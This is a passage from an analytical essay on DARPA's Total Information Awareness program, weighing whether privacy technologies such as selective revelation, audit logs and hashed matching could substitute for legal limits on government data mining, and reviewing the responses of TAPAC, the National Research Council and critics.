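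The increase in 2025 was about a third, though the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) described it as slight and noted that the number was still lower than in earlier years. The FBI wrote in its letter that about 28 percent of the 2025 queries returned any Section 702 information, down from 38 percent in 2024. A smaller total limits how many queries could have broken the rules, but finding out how many did requires reviewing the reasons for them.

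The rules were still in dispute in late 2026. In January 2025, a federal district court ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that searches of this kind ordinarily require a warrant. But agencies continued to search without one, according to *Decoding 702*, a guide by EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes the practice. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to pass a temporary extension, as the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported.

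The lapse did not stop the collection. The surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets collection continue until the certification expires, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published by the news site anoni.net. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore the law. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to put the extension in the annual defense bill, and members still disagreed about whether to require a warrant for searches of Americans' communications.

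## Could technical safeguards take the place of legal limits?

Supporters of TIA's privacy tools made three different claims for them, and people debating the program often confused these claims. The first was that software could replace a legal check, such as a judge's decision on a warrant. The second was that software could enforce the limits that Congress and the courts had set. The third was that good safeguards would justify searching records that the government should otherwise leave alone. A privacy appliance could enforce every rule and still leave people with less privacy if Congress allowed previously prohibited searches because the appliance existed.

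DARPA did not propose that technical safeguards replace the law. Its 2003 report to Congress recommended no new statutes and said agencies could use TIA's search tools only as far as existing law allowed, which might rule out some kinds of data entirely. Each agency would also need a legal review and its own oversight rules before deployment. But DARPA added that TIA's suitability would "depend heavily" on whether researchers succeeded with audit trails, anonymization and selective revelation. This was a mild form of the claim about wider access, because better tools would strengthen the case for deployment.

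The promise to obey existing law also offered less protection than it seemed to, because the law put few limits on searches of company records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect information people have given to a third party, such as a bank or telephone company. The National Research Council noted in 2008 that almost any agency could therefore obtain such records by subpoena, without first asking a judge. The Court has since narrowed the rule, notably in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned cellphone location records. In TIA's time, privacy law also barely regulated how agencies could analyze data they already had, so an appliance that enforced existing law would have had few rules to apply to a pattern-based search.

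### A judge's decision in software

Latanya Sweeney came closest to saying that software could replace a legal check. She modeled her version of selective revelation on the search warrant. An officer seeking a warrant brings facts to a judge, who typically asks how the officer or an informant knows them and whether the source is believable. In Sweeney's system, a data-mining algorithm replaces the officer, databases replace the informant, and a preset policy replaces the judge, backed by contracts and certifications from the organizations that collected the data. Whoever sets up the system decides in advance which laws permit which level of identification and what results the algorithm must produce before the software releases more.

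People would still write the rules, but nobody would judge individual cases. Sweeney observed that no judge or independent party reviewed surveillance of databases. She was trying to fill that gap, and an automatic check may well be better than none.

A judge decides whether there is good reason to suspect a particular person, while Sweeney's policy bases the release of information on how much the algorithm needs, given the reliable knowledge available. An algorithm that matches 200,000 innocent people may need a great deal of identifying detail to narrow its list. Its poor performance then becomes a reason to release more information, whereas a judge could treat it as a reason to refuse. A designer could add a limit on false matches, but someone would have to choose that limit and be accountable for it.

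The National Research Council gave another reason to keep a human decision, saying that agencies prepare better surveillance requests because they know they must justify them to a judge. The council was responding to the concern that court approval can look like a formality because courts rarely refuse such requests. A preset threshold would not create the same pressure to justify each request.

Sweeney's disease-detection system could not show whether technical safeguards could replace legal limits, because its software implemented a decision that legislators had already made in public health law. Legislators had made no such decision about pattern-based searches for terrorists.

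### The argument for wider access

*Countering Terrorism through Information and Privacy Protection Technologies* (Popp and Poindexter, 2006) draws the relationship between security and privacy as a curve. With any given technology, a society can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other, and its laws determine where on the curve it sits. Better privacy technology creates a new curve, with more security for the same amount of privacy.

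Popp and Poindexter's stated goal was to "maximize security at an acceptable level of privacy", so they would have used the whole improvement from the technology to increase security. A society could equally keep its present level of security and use the improvement to increase privacy, and the technology does not determine which it should choose. Popp and Poindexter also conceded that no established legal procedures governed pattern-based queries and that the country needed a new policy framework. Their plan relied on an outside legal authority to find probable cause before analysts acted, but the rules for its decisions did not yet exist.

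Their argument also depends on their working definition of a privacy violation, which requires a tangible loss. By that standard, a computer can search everyone's records without violating anyone's privacy, as long as nobody acts on its mistakes.

The definition fails in ordinary cases. By that definition, the Los Angeles police officer who looked up his ex-girlfriend did not violate her privacy by reading her file, because the tangible harm began only when he used the information to stalk her. Yet Popp and Poindexter designed the appliance's audit log to catch that kind of lookup, so it was meant to protect an interest that their definition left out.

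Dempsey and Rosenzweig used a broader idea of privacy, in which people keep some control over how others use information about them, even after disclosing it. They also worried that people who felt watched would avoid lawful activities such as flight training, a harm that can occur even if no analyst ever opens their records.

Popp and Poindexter could have made a more defensible argument by counting an automated search as a small loss of privacy and weighing it against the added security. A machine scanning records with the names hidden plausibly intrudes less than an officer reading a file. But this argument would depend on how much security the searches added, and nobody had shown that pattern-based searches would add any.

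### Using technology to enforce rules

Kim Taipale, a lawyer who directed a technology policy center, defended TIA's research without claiming that software could replace legal limits. In *Data Mining and Domestic Security* (2003), he wrote that technical features could not remove privacy concerns by themselves but could make familiar legal controls workable. For example, a judge can order an agency to reveal names only in certain cases, but the order protects little if every analyst can already see the names on screen. In a later article, *Technology, Security and Privacy*, he proposed keeping knowledge of what people did separate from knowledge of who they were. He thought law alone offered only "brittle" protection, and that using such technology should require a stronger justification when the crime was less serious.

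Dempsey worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, and Rosenzweig at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Their 2004 paper likewise called for a combination of "policy, law, and technology". It describes how a database could enforce rules about the purpose of a search. The analyst states a purpose for each query, and the database checks whether this analyst may search for that purpose and whether the purpose justifies the fields requested. It then returns only records whose labels permit the use. If it refuses a query, it can show the analyst which rule applies and what further approval to seek.

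Such a system would prevent many careless violations, but it could not verify the stated purpose. An officer looking up an ex-girlfriend could enter "counterterrorism".

The paper also proposed a way to compare a government watch list with an airline's passenger list without either side handing over its list. Both sides would run their entries through the same hash function and compare the resulting fingerprints. Only matching entries would lead to a disclosure, perhaps after separate legal approval. However, someone could compute the fingerprint of every possible telephone number and see which ones appear in the other side's data. Mixing a secret text into every entry stops outsiders from doing this, but not the participants, who know the secret. The method would therefore also need institutional safeguards, and Dempsey and Rosenzweig suggested capping the number of queries, for instance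 at 500 a day, or having a third party who did not know the secret hold the fingerprints.

Limits on collecting information about U.S. persons might keep an intelligence agency out of commercial databases, which mostly cover Americans. Under this proposal, the agency could search hashed data for particular foreigners without ever receiving the Americans' records. That would respect the purpose of the limits, but it would also let the government search databases that the limits had kept closed. Dempsey and Rosenzweig left open what legal standard should apply to searches of anonymized commercial data. They were mainly concerned with known suspects and were skeptical, to different degrees, of pattern-based searches.

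They also sorted the dangers of government data searches by whether the technical tools would help. The table gives their assessment, with examples mostly from their paper.

| Danger | Example | Would the tools help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken identity | An innocent passenger shares a name with a suspect | No |
| Faulty inference | Police arrest a man who got his driver's license minutes apart from a hijacker | No |
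| Intentional abuse | A former drug agent sells police data to private investigators | Yes |
| Security breach | Thieves take health data on more than 500,000 people from a military contractor | Yes |
| Mission creep | Officials use a counterterrorism system for ordinary crime | Yes |
| Feeling watched | People avoid flight training | Yes |

Faulty inference is the main danger of pattern-based search, TIA's most distinctive method, because nearly everyone who matches a pattern is likely to be innocent. The privacy-protecting tools would have helped least with this problem. Dempsey and Rosenzweig wanted better data, oversight and a way for wrongly suspected people to clear themselves.

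### The dispute over "fishing expeditions"

Cameron Sturdevant's eWeek column *Privacy Appliance is Anything But* (2003) urged technology managers to oppose PARC's project. It called the appliance a tool for "fishing expeditions" because analysts would search company records for patterns from invented scenarios instead of seeking evidence for a specific legal case. A second eWeek column, *Pull the Plug on Privacy Appliances* (2003), predicted that such searches would become routine and that companies would have to bear the cost.

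PARC's president, Mark Bernstein, replied the following week that he shared many of Sturdevant's concerns but that the column had misrepresented the work. He defended it by citing the data owners' control over access and the warrant-like approval needed to see names. Teresa Lunt had made a similar defense in an Associated Press story that July. According to a summary in KDnuggets' *Teresa Lunt "Privacy protection device" to limit government investigation* (2003), she said many people wrongly believed that the government would pool consumer data in a central database.

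Bernstein and Lunt addressed the fear that officials would browse through named records, but not the complaint about fishing expeditions, because their legal check came after the search. An analyst could search millions of people's records for a pattern without suspecting any of them, and would need a warrant only to learn who matched.

The owners' veto was also a weak protection. Sturdevant had pointed out that companies' privacy statements typically let them disclose customer data whenever the law required it, and often on looser grounds. A company has little reason to resist a request that it has already told its customers it may grant. But even without the appliance, agencies could still have obtained company records by subpoena, with no device to hide the names.

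David Sobel, EPIC's general counsel, objected even to the later warrant. He said court-ordered surveillance for a crime that nobody had yet committed was "completely alien to our judicial system", Route Fifty reported. This is too broad, since conspiring to carry out an attack is itself a crime and judges issue warrants to investigate conspiracies. His objection is stronger when the only evidence is that someone's purchases fit a pattern.

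Some civil-liberties advocates wanted new laws as well as less surveillance. In Nextgov's *Data tools outstrip laws, policies* (2008), Barry Steinhardt of the ACLU said existing laws were "just outdated" and did not take this kind of searching into account. Better technology could not have resolved this complaint, which differs from Sturdevant's.

### What official reviewers recommended

Three official reviews examined TIA or the issues it raised, and none accepted technical safeguards as a substitute for legal or institutional control.

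The Department of Defense Inspector General recommended a privacy impact assessment before such research continued, and an ombudsman to examine each technology from a privacy perspective. The Pentagon's director of research and engineering agreed with both recommendations, but wanted the assessments to focus on specific uses and take place before a tool went into operation. The Inspector General wanted them earlier because DARPA might otherwise build systems that agencies could not deploy or fully use without expensive changes.

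Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had also appointed an outside panel of eight, the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee (TAPAC), in February 2003. Its 2004 report, *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism*, called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends". The report supported data mining against terrorism but warned that searches of data about unsuspected Americans, without adequate grounds, could become a modern version of general searches, the open-ended searches that the framers of the Bill of Rights wanted to prevent.

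John Marsh, a panel member and former secretary of the Army, explained the panel's recommendations at a hearing in August 2004 (House Judiciary Committee, *Privacy and Civil Liberties in the Hands of the Government*, 2005). An agency head would have to authorize data mining in a written finding that the system worked, that no equally effective but less intrusive method was available, and that the rate of false matches was acceptable. DARPA could not have supported such a finding for TIA's pattern-based searches in 2003, because it had no results on false alarms.

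Data mining that used identifiable information about U.S. persons would also need a court's approval, preferably from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court could approve a single search or a whole program, and in an emergency it could rule afterward. The panel wanted technical safeguards too, including anonymization wherever practicable and a tamper-resistant record of who used the data.

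The court requirement drew the most opposition. The Computing Research Association (2004) noted that Heather Mac Donald of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Two of the panel's own members, Floyd Abrams and William Coleman, wrote separate statements disagreeing about how far to balance privacy against security, according to ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004).

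TAPAC's recommendations also had a technical weakness, because they made the legal safeguard depend on a loosely defined technical one. The panel required court approval when an agency needed identifying information or could not practicably use anonymized data, so an agency could search anonymized data without a judge's approval. But the panel counted data as anonymized if someone had removed, encrypted or obscured names, addresses, telephone numbers and similar details. Records grouped under a linking code, like those of the invented person 7731, could pass that test and still identify someone.

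The National Research Council was more doubtful about the technology. It called encryption and audit logs "necessary but not sufficient" for independent oversight, and described privacy-preserving examination of identifiable records as "fundamentally a contradiction in terms". It contrasted this with a checkpoint scanner, which can indicate whether someone is carrying a weapon without showing anyone an image of their body. A scanner can do this because the features of a weapon are known, but no one has a comparably reliable profile of a terrorist.

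The council asked Congress to reconsider the law and to seriously consider limiting how agencies use personal information, as well as how they collect it. Limits on use matter when the data already exist and agencies can obtain them easily. The council admitted that people who distrust the government would find such limits less reassuring, because officials could break them more easily than limits on collection.

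Officials can also change a limit openly. In May 2003, the head of the Transportation Security Administration told Congress that CAPPS II, a planned passenger-screening system, was a tool for aviation security and not for law enforcement. By August, the official notice said the system would also look for people wanted for violent crimes. Software could have enforced the original purpose, but the officials who changed that purpose could also have ordered the software changed. If a statute had limited the system to aviation security, they would have had to go to Congress first.

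### Was the funding ban a "Pyrrhic victory"?

Taipale titled his discussion of how TIA ended "A Pyrrhic 'Victory.'" He argued that stopping government research would eventually reduce privacy, because agencies would turn to other technologies developed without oversight. Those technologies might lack the features that let judges and auditors control them.

Much of this prediction came true. TIA's analysis tools found new sponsors, while PARC's privacy work did not. Data mining was also widespread outside TIA. In May 2004 the General Accounting Office counted 122 federal data-mining projects that involved personal information, 88 operating and 34 planned. Of these 122 projects, 36 used data from private companies. Marsh, whose panel wanted both data mining and legal limits on it, told Congress that blocking DARPA's privacy research was "regrettable".

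But Taipale's argument also requires that agencies would have adopted the privacy tools if TIA had survived, and DARPA's conduct gives little reason to expect this. DARPA had scheduled the search tools well ahead of the safeguards and designed its prototypes to stay with the agencies that tested them. No law would have required those agencies to install a privacy appliance later, and they might have resisted one that slowed their work. Sweeney's experience is another reason for doubt, since officials stopped paying for her privacy software even though Congress had allowed her program to continue.

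The ban also restricted where and against whom agencies could deploy the surviving tools, which the appliance could not have done. These restrictions did not depend on unfinished software. But the work continued in secret, so it was hard for outsiders to check whether agencies obeyed them.

Congress could have kept the restrictions and still paid for privacy research by adding Genisys Privacy Protection to the four projects it exempted by name. Taipale's argument is therefore a good criticism of how broadly Congress wrote the ban, but a much weaker case for continuing TIA.
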